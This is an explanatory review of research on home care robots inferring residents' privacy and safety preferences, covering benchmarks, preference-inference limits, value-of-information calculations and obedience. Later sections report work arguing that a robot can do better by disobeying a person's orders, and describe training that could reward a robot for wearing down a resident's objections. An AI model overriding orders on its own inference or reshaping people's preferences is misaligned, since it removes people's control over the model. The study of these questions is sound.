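Large models can follow an instruction to respect privacy, although they often fail at the task when they do. This doesn't establish that they are easier to steer than the small ones, because the exact rule specified a behaviour (not entering someone's bedroom without permission), while the prompts in *RobotValues* named a value and left the model to work out what it required. A robot that has learned a resident's priorities might do better to give them to its model as concrete instructions.

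When a model isn't given the rule, its main difficulty seems to be noticing that a norm applies. Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 22% of scenes when told only the goal, and in 25% when Zhao and colleagues added five general norms from a large database. Describing the relevant facts in the scene raised this to 67%, nearly as high as the 70% for stating the rule. In the bedroom scenes, however, the "description" included an instruction to consider whether to go in, which is close to stating the rule.

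A robot often learns a resident's wishes from what it sees or overhears, not from a rule in its prompt. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respect such wishes. A model watches a video of someone hiding an object and hears them say they want it kept private. Someone else, who doesn't know this, then asks the robot to move everything on the desk. The model has to select the two actions that help without touching the hidden object and leave out a third that would move it.

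Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly the right two of three actions in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random answers. Most of the other models scored below 30%, and some selected all three actions more than half the time. Replacing the sound with text made little difference, so processing audio wasn't the main problem. In a separate test of social awareness, nine out of ten models chose to talk to a resident when bringing her water, even if she was on the phone.

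An earlier benchmark from the same group found that a model can choose an action that respects privacy and still write a plan that violates it. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) gave 16 models written descriptions of similar situations. When GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting chose from three actions, it always avoided the one that violated privacy. When it wrote its own plans, 78% of them disturbed the private object. Almost none of the plans completed the task either, so some of the violations may come from bad planning rather than from giving privacy a low priority. Even so, a designer who tested this model only with multiple-choice questions would have missed these violations.

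The models gave much better answers in emergencies. In one scenario, the robot hears a cry for help from a neighbouring flat and sees erratic movement behind the window. Given two options, the models chose the one that put the urgent concern ahead of privacy at least 95% of the time. Shen and colleagues wrote these cases to have a clear answer by American norms. A model that handles them well may be no help when there is no clear answer, such as when someone has been silent in the bathroom for twenty minutes.

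All these tests used simulated scenes or written descriptions, and newer models than these were available by December 2026. They may do better.

### A profile, an example or a written rule

Language models seem to favour privacy strongly when they are asked about data instead of actions. In *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 450 people about 50 scenarios in which a home robot records something personal. They asked, for example, whether the robot should tell the people involved or anonymise what it has recorded. They then put the same questions to ten language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

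Six of the models gave the more private answer to every two-option question. This matched about 87% of people's answers, because most people wanted privacy, but it was wrong every time somebody wanted something else. The results probably differ from those in *RobotValues* because anonymising a recording takes nothing away from the person in the scenario, while leaving a crying woman alone means not comforting her. So a designer can't assume that a model that favours privacy in questions about data will also keep the robot out of the bathroom.

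Sullivan and colleagues also tried several ways of telling the models about a particular person. Scores from a questionnaire on her general attitudes to privacy barely helped. Adding a full example of her answers in one other scenario helped much more. On questions with three or more options, agreement with her actual answers rose by about 12 percentage points on average.

One concrete case helped the model more than a general description did, which counts against the idea of a value profile. Part of the gain came from copying. Grok 3, the best model overall, repeated all of the example's answers in 42% of the new scenarios. Copying an earlier table also worked best in Newman's dinner-table study. But copying can fail when the new situation is different, and Grok's answers were sometimes too relaxed about privacy when the example was relaxed. The prompt also included the person's own rating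 of how private the new scenario was, which a robot would normally have to guess.

A third possibility is to turn what the resident wants into a written rule. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put lists of plain-language rules, called constitutions, at the start of a model's prompt. They had AI models generate rules from pictures of undesirable situations and from hospital injury reports, then amend the rules to handle difficult cases. Amending one constitution raised the model's agreement with people about which actions were undesirable, from 69% to 81%. The best constitution reached 84%.

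Rules need to fit different laws and cultures, so Sermanet and colleagues don't propose one constitution for every robot. They argue that people can read and change rules written in plain language. A resident could add her own: "If I don't answer after 20 minutes in the bathroom, phone my neighbour." Her rule would only influence the model's choice, whereas a separate layer enforces a SLEEC rule. The 84% figure measures how well a model judges proposed actions, and GPT-5's plans show that good judgement doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Before she relies on her rule, somebody should test it by staying silent behind the closed bathroom door for 20 minutes to see whether the robot phones.

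## Why can the inference be wrong even with a lot of data?

After observing the camera switch for two evenings, the robot was still unsure how the resident weighs privacy against safety. More evenings would help only if the robot is right about her options, the values behind her choices and how she chooses. If it is wrong about any of these, more data can make it more certain of a wrong answer.

### Different people can behave alike

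Under the noisy choice model, the chance that she switches the camera off depends only on β(2w − 1), which is her choice consistency times the gap between her privacy weight w and her safety weight 1 − w. A woman with w = 0.8 and β = 1 cares far more about privacy than safety but chooses erratically. A woman with w = 0.6 and β = 3 prefers privacy only slightly but acts on that preference more reliably. The product is 0.6 for both, so both switch the camera off on about 65% of evenings, and a robot that watched only the switch could not tell them apart even after ten years.

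The difference matters once the stakes change. Suppose an action would add twice as much safety as it takes away in privacy. The lost privacy is worth w to each woman and the added safety is worth 2(1 − w), so the privacy is worth 3w − 2 more than the safety. That is 0.4 for the first woman, who wants to be left alone, and −0.2 for the second, who wants the robot to act.

Watching them in this new conflict would solve the problem. The first woman would choose privacy about 60% of the time and the second about 35%, so the evidence from around 25 such choices would usually favour the right description by 20 to 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that evidence from several environments can narrow down a person's possible goals. But a robot rarely gets 25 chances to see someone choose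 in a serious conflict. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, still describes the problem as ill-posed because many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

### Preferences or mistakes?

In the camera example, the robot knew what form her mistakes take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a robot could learn without knowing how rational a person is. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. They prove that even if the robot knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

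Three explanations always fit a resident who switches her camera off every evening:

- She wants exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the exact opposite, and gets everything perfectly wrong.
- She wants nothing at all, and just happens to behave this way.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any complete explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three explanations above are hardly any longer than that description, because each adds only a trivial rule. A sensible explanation needs more information, such as how much she exaggerates small risks and how often she forgets things. If the robot reverses both the wants and the planner in that explanation,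 the two changes cancel out and the predicted behaviour stays the same. The program is barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish her values from their opposites.

The argument is limited because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, and because Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are complex. Also, no designer would let a robot conclude that a woman who switches her camera off every night wants to be filmed, but the designer has to exclude this explanation because the data can't rule it out.

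A resident may leave her alarm pendant at the back of a drawer because she keeps forgetting it, or because she would rather risk lying on the floor after a fall than wear it. She would probably welcome a reminder every morning in the first case, but would resent one in the second. Watching the drawer for another year won't show the robot which is true.

Varied situations help less here than they did with β, because an unknown pattern of mistakes can also explain whatever she does in the new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. One is that few people want to lie injured on a bathroom floor, and the inference about the resident depends heavily on it.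 However, judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, so the robot's conclusions will partly reflect the judgements of whoever designed it.

Other kinds of evidence can also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, somebody could read her code to see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner.

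Nobody can inspect the resident's reasoning directly, but she can explain her choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines people's choices between pairs of options with their reasons for choosing. If the resident said "I keep forgetting it," that would settle the question of the pendant, provided that she knows her own reasons and is willing to admit them.

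### Missing values and missing options

A robot with only privacy and safety on its list would misread a door shut against a draught as a wish for privacy, just as it misread her dislike of its noisy fan. If it scores the shut door like the switched-off camera, with β at 3, ten such evenings would make it more than 99% sure that the highest privacy weight it considers is the right one. If warmth were also on the list, the robot would discover its mistake after a week of mild weather in which she left the door open.

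The error is harder to notice when the real reason resembles privacy. Perhaps she shuts the door because she uses incontinence pads and would be ashamed if anyone she knows saw them. If she doesn't come out of the bathroom, a robot that had inferred a moderate concern for privacy might phone the neighbour, because its table rates the call as less intrusive than going in. But she might much rather have the robot find her than the neighbour.

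The robot can also be wrong about what she could have done. If it assumes the pendant was within reach, it can mistake her failure to press it for a wish to be left alone, when the pendant may have been hanging in the bedroom. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman and colleagues showing that being wrong about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

A robot can infer the opposite of what a choice meant if it is wrong about which options the person was comparing. ARIIA's *Privacy and safety*, a research summary from an Australian aged-care organisation, reports that some older people accept surveillance technology because it lets them go on living at home, which they consider more private than a care facility. A robot that compares "camera" with "no camera" would infer that such a person cares little about privacy, when she may have accepted the camera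 to protect her privacy.

### A wrong model of how people choose

The noisy choice model is a guess about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model would still let a robot with unlimited data meet each of two standards. The lower standard is to identify the best course of action by the person's own preferences, and the higher is to rank every possible course of action as she would.

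| What the robot has wrong | Finds her best course of action | Ranks all courses of action correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice consistency, β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of her mistakes, though in every situation she still picks the best action most often | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| How much less she counts the future than the present | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| What her actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

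A model in which people always choose the best option tolerates no errors at all, so allowing for noise is a real improvement.

The result for β applies only to the setting in which the robot has observed her. If the woman has w = 0.8 and β = 1 but the robot assumes her β is 3, it will infer a privacy weight of 0.6. That weight gives the right answer about the camera but the wrong one when the safety gain is twice the privacy loss. In a related result, Skalse and Abate prove that if the consequences of actions change between the old setting and the new one, none of the standard models guarantees the right answer, even when the choice model is correct.

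A robot can easily misjudge how much weight a person gives the future. Suppose a session of balance exercises reduces the resident's comfort by 1 point today but makes her steadier next month, and she skips it. A robot that assumes she counts next month as much as today will conclude that the extra safety is worth less than 1 point to her. If she counts next month only a quarter as much, it could be worth almost 4. A robot can just as easily misjudge what she expects to happen. She may leave the pendant alone because she thinks it summons an ambulance. If the robot knows that the pendant only rings her daughter and assumes she knows this too, it could mistake her dread of ambulances for a wish to keep her daughter away.

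The 2022 results require an exact match. To measure how far off the inferred preferences can be, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the two standards with a distance between the true and inferred preferences. They concluded that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences, though they had supposed that a slight error about the future or about consequences would leave the robot nearly right.

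These errors can happen, but they aren't necessarily typical. A robot that estimates weights for two or three values has fewer ways to go wrong than one that considers every possible goal, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results may not hold under such restrictions. Better models of how people choose should also help. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Researchers have built models of people who are impatient or dislike risk, though learning the choice model from data has proved difficult in practice.

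People may also still be finding out what they like. In her first week with the robot, a resident might try keeping it by the bed at night, then in the hall, then downstairs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of learner. If the robot can assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time, the most it can learn, however long it watches, is which option suits her best. It can't learn how much better that option is, which it needs to know to weigh privacy against safety. If her choices gradually settle into the noisy choice model, the robot can also infer the strength of her preferences from how often she picks each option.

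### Habit, effort and being watched

Some of what a person does has little to do with her values. She may switch the camera off at ten because she switches everything off at ten. She may leave it on because her fingers are stiff and the switch is small. After an operation, she may put up with a bathroom sensor that she would refuse when healthy.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* offers a partial remedy for cases where people find a behaviour physically or mentally difficult to demonstrate. The robot asks about features on which the demonstrations vary widely, because people who consistently act on a feature vary little on it. In a simulation and in a study with people and a real robot arm, this method recovered preferences better than asking at random or passively collecting data. If the resident manages the camera switch only on days when her hands are good, the robot would detect the variation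 and ask about it, but if she can never manage the switch, the robot would have no variation to detect.

Being watched can also change behaviour. In slides for a talk, Berridge (2021), a social work researcher, quotes a client of the food-delivery service Meals on Wheels who would be afraid to do anything while monitored, such as going to the refrigerator for something forbidden. If the client stayed away from the refrigerator because a robot was in the kitchen, the robot would probably overestimate how much health matters to them.

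In *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to prepare a surprise party for a caregiver. The participants worked in a test house and imagined that the caregiver was monitoring them. Six had a camera on the wall, six had a robot that stood still, and six had a robot that followed them around. Some participants covered the camera, walked backwards or hid flowers behind their backs.

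Four of the six people with the wall camera did something of this kind, but only two of the twelve with a robot did. The researchers had expected the robots to prompt more hiding. They call the difference significant, but its p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual cutoff, and the evidence is weak with so few people.

If the difference is real, it is a problem for a robot that infers privacy weights from hiding. Participants got their devices at random, so the two groups probably valued privacy about equally, yet the robot would have concluded that the group with the robot cared much less about privacy than the group with the camera. In interviews, several participants who hadn't hidden anything said that it had never occurred to them, and others had assumed that the caregiver was already on the way and couldn't be watching, so they may still have minded being seen.

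On average, participants also expected monitoring to make them less comfortable having sex or taking a shower at home, but more comfortable exercising or dancing around the house, perhaps because help would be available if they fell. A robot that compared its first month in a home with its second would miss this change, because it would never have seen how the person lived before it arrived.

What people say about privacy often doesn't match what they do, so asking them may give a different answer from watching them. Caine and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shopping online disclosed personal information they had said they wanted to protect. Other researchers have attributed the gap to limited information, weak self-control and the difficulty of thinking through the consequences. Caine and colleagues add that people may not realise what they are revealing, or to whom.

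A robot should treat these explanations differently. If the resident doesn't know that the robot is recording, her relaxed behaviour is no evidence of how much weight she gives to privacy. If she knows and lets it record because switching it off is a nuisance, her behaviour shows what she prefers at that moment, though she may regret the choice later. Caine and colleagues do not report whether the participants with the strongest stated concerns were the ones who hid, so we can't tell from their study how large the gap between stated concerns and behaviour is among older people at home.

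The same behaviour may also have different causes in different families. Berridge and colleagues (2019) found that social values and context strongly affect how culturally diverse people use the same monitoring technology. A robot that has learned what a covered camera usually means in one community may therefore misread it in another.

### Preferences that change, and robots that change them

The inference can also be wrong because the resident's weights change. Suppose she switches the camera off for 60 evenings, then has a fall and leaves it on every evening from then on. With the earlier numbers (possible privacy weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and β = 3), the robot would still treat 0.8 as the most likely weight for 25 evenings after the fall. It would then switch to 0.5, which fits neither period, and would reach 0.2 only about 140 evenings after the fall. The more data it had from before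 the fall, the longer this would take. The robot could count old evidence less, but then it might mistake one anxious week for a lasting change.

The robot's actions can also change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics so that the AI's actions can alter the person's reward function. In one example, a man at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but after seeing some he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings, each made at the time, will show him the theories despite the first loss, because the later gains outweigh it from the third step onwards.

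A care robot could do something similar without any intention to manipulate. If a resident doesn't want it in the bathroom but it comes in every day anyway, she may stop objecting after a month and even feel safer with it there. If its designers score it on how satisfied she is over a year, training could favour wearing her down.

The robot therefore has to serve either her preferences at one particular time or some combination of her preferences at different times. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities.

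| Whose judgement the robot serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Rewards the robot for making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Ignores her earlier objections if she finally approves |
| Hers at the start | Can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Hers as it would have developed without the robot | Gives up on helping her develop better preferences, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
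| Hers at each moment, provided the robot doesn't alter how her preferences develop | May leave the robot almost nothing it can do |
| Hers right now, ignoring the future | Some influence pays off immediately, and the robot can't plan |
| One version of her that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick, and serving that version can still change her |
| Every version she could become, acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

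A robot that learns her weights in the first month and then keeps them fixed is following the third option. Relearning them every year doesn't necessarily help, because if the robot has spent the year reinforcing her original preferences, she may express them again.

The last option is the most cautious, but it can leave her without help. If even one version of her would hate the robot coming into the bathroom, it stays outside, even though she may be lying on the floor. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

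In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. They argue that people partly form their preferences by interacting with the things around them. Asking can therefore change the answer. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. Likewise, a resident might agree to "Shall I check that you're safe in the bathroom?" but refuse "May I look at you in the bathroom?"

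Choosing an option can also strengthen the preference for it, mostly when that preference was weak or uncertain. If she switches the camera off one evening almost at random, she may like having it off a little more the next evening. The robot would then overestimate how much she cared about privacy at the start.

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems influence preferences, for instance by checking that people endorse the changes on reflection and that nobody is manipulating them. A designer using this framework would still need a way to measure whether a particular resident endorses a particular change.

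It is uncertain how strongly home robots change people's lasting preferences. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) points to evidence that recommendation systems can influence what people want over time, and predicts the same for robots. But it cites a repeated driving experiment in which robots quickly lost their ability to influence people. A resident who no longer objects to the robot in her bathroom may have come to want it there or may have given up complaining, and the robot would see the same behaviour either way.

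## When should the robot act, ask, wait or call for help?

Suppose a resident's bathroom door has been shut for twenty minutes. Even if the robot has estimated her value weights carefully, it will still be unsure of them, but it has to decide what to do. Waiting is also a decision, and a risky one, because she may be lying on the floor.

The standard rule is to average over all the weights the robot still thinks possible:

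expected U(a) = the sum, over every possible w, of P(w) · U(a | w)

P(w) is the posterior probability of a set of weights w, and U(a | w) is how good action a would be for someone with those weights. The robot averages U(a | w) over P(w) for each action and takes the action with the highest average. After the two evenings at the camera switch, the average privacy weight was about 0.71. With that weight and the first section's scores, waiting averages 3.1, phoning the neighbour 0.3 and going in −3.1, so the robot should wait.

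Those scores contain a fixed guess about how dangerous waiting is. A robot can do better by estimating how likely it is that something is wrong.

### Twenty minutes at the bathroom door

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that one visit in 500 ends in an emergency from which she does not come out, and that her other visits follow the same bell curve as before, with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. By Bayes' rule, once she has been inside for t minutes,

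P(emergency) = 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.998 × the share of ordinary visits longer than t)

About 16% of ordinary visits last more than 15 minutes, so the chance of an emergency at that point is 1.2%. Only 2.3% last more than 20 minutes, so by then the chance is 8%. At 25 minutes it is 60%.

We can score a missed emergency as 100 points of harm. Going in when nothing is wrong adds 5 points if the resident doesn't much mind and 20 if she guards her privacy. Some difference of this kind is realistic, since residents in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) were generally willing to let a robot into their rooms but differed over how far it should respect their physical privacy. Knocking adds 1 point for the disturbance, plus 2 for the delay if there is an emergency.

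| Action at 20 minutes | Expected cost if a needless entry costs 5 | Expected cost if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and never check | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Go straight in | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Knock, and go in only if she doesn't answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the robot could only wait or go in, the right choice would depend on the resident's preference. It should go in to the first resident and leave the second alone. But knocking is much better than either option for both residents, so the robot doesn't need to know which one is behind the door. A quick question can often replace a guess about someone's values. This one works because it is about whether she is hurt, and once the robot knows that, both residents want the same thing from it.

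If the robot can't knock, it should go in once the chance of an emergency exceeds c / (100 + c), where c is the harm of a needless entry. This threshold is 4.8% for the first resident, reached after about 19 minutes, and 16.7% for the second, reached after about 22 minutes. The second resident minds an intrusion four times as much but gets only three more minutes of privacy, because very long visits are extremely rare when visit lengths follow a bell curve.

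Real visits probably don't follow a bell curve. Suppose one visit in 50, or roughly one a week, is an hour-long bath. The chance of an emergency then levels off at about 9% until the hour is up. The robot should go in to the first resident after 20 minutes, but leave the second alone for the full hour. So a person's weights matter most when the facts stay unclear for a long time, and being able to hear bathwater running may help the robot more than another month of watching the camera switch.

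The table also makes knocking immediately look better than it is, because "wait" there means never checking. A robot can instead wait one more minute and then knock. On the original bell curve, about two in five of the ordinary visits that reach 20 minutes end within the next minute. If each minute of delay in an emergency loses 2 points, the best time to knock is about 22 minutes, and the robot would disturb her needlessly about once every three weeks. A robot that knocked as soon as knocking was better than never checking would knock at 14 minutes, and this would happen more than once a day.

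### What an answer is worth

The robot could also have asked about her values in advance, say at breakfast. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a needless entry would be a loss of 5 points to her and a 30% chance that it would be a loss of 20. The average is 9.5, so at 20 minutes the expected loss is 8.7 if the robot goes in and 8.1 if it waits. If it can't knock, it should wait, even though she would probably want it to go in. A robot that acted only on the most likely set of weights would wrongly go in.

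If the robot knew how she felt, it would go in if she didn't much mind and wait if she did, at an average cost of 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 8.1, or about 5.6. Her answer would therefore save about 2.5 points. If the robot were already 95% sure that she didn't much mind, the answer would save only 0.5.

This saving is the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Under the rule in *Value of Information* (2026), the robot should ask if the expected utility of acting after the answer exceeds the utility of acting now by more than the utility lost by asking. An answer that couldn't change what the robot does has no value, however uncertain the robot is.

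A robot can ask about a person's values once and use the answer on every later occasion, but it has to ask whether she is all right on each visit. This is a good reason to discuss emergencies early and calmly, as Misselhorn proposed, and to knock only when the robot needs to check on her.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns separate penalties to interrupting a person, to the time she takes to answer and to each period in which the task remains unfinished. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) adds the effort of teaching a robot and of monitoring one she doesn't trust. At breakfast, the delay does almost no harm. In the bathroom, the interruption may be slight, but a long conversation through the door could be dangerous if she needs help.

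### When the question doesn't settle it

In the first section, the robot called through the door and heard nothing. The more reliably the resident answers when she is well, the more strongly this silence suggests an emergency. If she misses one call in ten when well and could never answer in an emergency, silence at 20 minutes raises the chance of an emergency from 8% to 47%. The expected loss from waiting is then 47 points, while the expected loss from going in is 2.7 for the first resident and 10.6 for the second, so the robot should go in for either one.

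But suppose she takes out her hearing aids to wash and misses half of all calls. Silence then raises the chance only to 15%. The expected harm is 15 for waiting and either 4.2 or 17 for going in, so the better choice again depends on her preference. The robot should try something she is more likely to notice, such as flashing the bathroom light.

An answer can also mislead, because someone with dementia may not know where the voice is coming from, or may call "I'm fine" out of habit while sitting on the floor. Knocking stops being the best choice for the first resident if she would give that reply in more than about 43% of emergencies. Her breakfast answer is also less reliable if she no longer remembers giving it or didn't understand what she was agreeing to. A designer would then have to rely more on what people who know her well say, and on signs that don't depend on speech.

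*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for the chance that a person's answer will be useless or wrong. A simulated robot arm has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair adds 1 point to the robot's penalty, a wrong one adds 10, and a question adds 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time.

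If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 points for acting and 5.4 for asking. If it is right 80% of the time, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8. The two are equal at 59%, so the robot should ask below that accuracy and act above it. This threshold rises to 82% if the question itself adds only 1 point to the penalty. If the question adds 10, the robot should never ask.

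They also tested what happens when people answer in ordinary language. The scripted person had previously named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the replies described it more naturally, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one of the four models tested and from 77% to 48% for another, while the other two barely changed. An old woman who has fallen in the bathroom is unlikely to use the robot's wording, so designers should test a care robot on phrases people really use, such as "I've had a bit of a tumble".

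### How well robots decide when to ask

When Pathak and Krishna let the same six vision-language models decide whether to ask, the models decided badly. None adjusted sensibly as the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10. Three asked every time at every cost, and one asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when that cost was low. The models' stated confidence was no use in predicting whether they were right. These were fairly small open models, so larger ones may do better. Still, Pathak and Krishna sensibly recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and explicit costs, not on a model's stated confidence.

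*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that adds a value-of-information calculation to a language model. REVOIR keeps a short, weighted list of things the user might want. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers, updates the list for each one, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the gain exceeds the penalty for asking.

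REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Given some examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a system that always asked, by about six percentage points, so asking more doesn't automatically lead to better help. But a language model played all the users, so the tests didn't account for people getting tired of questions.

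*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that takes into account the burden of interrupting people. The penalty for interrupting is high just after the robot has asked something, then falls steadily to a minimum. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot asked about 1.9 questions per meal. With a small language model, its mistakes fell from 4.9 to 4.1 per meal, and it named the right dish 75% of the time, up from 58%. With a larger model, it made 3.1 mistakes per meal. The researchers tried it with people only three times.

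A robot can reasonably pause between questions in a kitchen, but it should not delay knocking on the bathroom door to check for a fall because it asked about tea five minutes ago. Ghose and colleagues' robot compares the burden of interrupting with how uncertain it is, but does not account for how much depends on the answer. It would therefore have as much reason to ask when unsure whether someone wants red or white sauce as when equally unsure whether someone has fallen.

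*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a table of costs to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The system estimates the probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is safe, the robot acts when it is more than about 95% sure that it is (18/19), refuses when the chance of danger is above 60%, and otherwise asks.

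A care home can make its robot more careful by having the designer raise the penalty for unsafe actions. The robot will then interrupt people with more questions, but it won't refuse any more often.

Derner set the system up with household instructions, then tested it unchanged on instructions for a factory robot and a delivery robot, and on another research group's smart-home instructions. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In the household tests, its average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler ways of using the same language models, one of which gave the model the cost table and asked it to choose. The tests used written instructions, and no robot moved. Derner also defined the set of candidate variants after seeing test results, so a new test would be useful.

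Robots can also ask better questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out what a person's earlier teaching left unclear, then shows two possible actions that differ mainly in that respect and asks which is better. It also explains what to pay attention to. In simulation, these targeted questions improved on standard questioning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. A user study supported both the targeting and the explanations.

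A care robot that had learned a lot about the resident's preferences for the camera but nothing about what she would want after a fall could ask, "If you don't answer me, should I come in or phone your neighbour?" If the robot tells her to think only about privacy, it could misread her answer, because the method assumes that nothing else affected it. She may have said "phone" because she doubts that the robot could lift her.

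### Should it obey the order to stay out?

The robot's uncertainty also affects how it should treat a direct order. It helps to think of the person and the robot as players in an assistance game, an idea that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both players act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The robot's fixed aim is to do well by her standards, which doesn't require it to want coffee itself when she wants coffee. It therefore has a reason to learn her standards, and she has a reason to teach it.

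In one example from the paper, a person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.55 to her and a staple 0.45. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.10. A robot that saw this would make 90 more, worth 49.5. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.1 on her own work and gains 0.5 on the robot's. Similarly, a resident at home might call out "still in the bath!" when she needs nothing, just to teach the robot what a long bath sounds like.

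A robot that misses such hints can be hard to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot assumes that she is simply building, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. Her best move towards the shape she wants is also a sensible move towards the other one, so it can at most double the robot's odds on the right shape. If the robot starts 70% sure of the wrong shape, it will still be 54% sure after her best move, so it will build the wrong shape whatever she does. This happens whenever it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

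Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chose her move partly to tell it something. Some researchers worry that this assumption backfires with people who aren't trying to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fisac answer that it at least makes the robot more responsive to what the person does.

A person gives an order such as "don't follow me" to tell the robot something, but the order can still be a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot does better by working out what a person wants than by doing what she says. In each round of the model, the person gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. An obedient robot always follows the order, while an inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate her weights, then takes the action that is best by that estimate.

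If a person always orders what is best for her, the ideal robot obeys every time. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by disobeying some orders, because the pattern of her orders shows what she wants even when a single one is wrong. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

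A wrong model can reverse the result. In simulations where the person cared about ten features and the robot's model left some out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than necessary, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed. So a designer who isn't sure whether embarrassment, noise or warmth matters to residents should include all three in the model.

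In the extreme case, no weighting of the robot's values could explain an order. If safety were the only value on its list, the robot could never find a reason to stay out of the bathroom, so it would never obey an order to do so.

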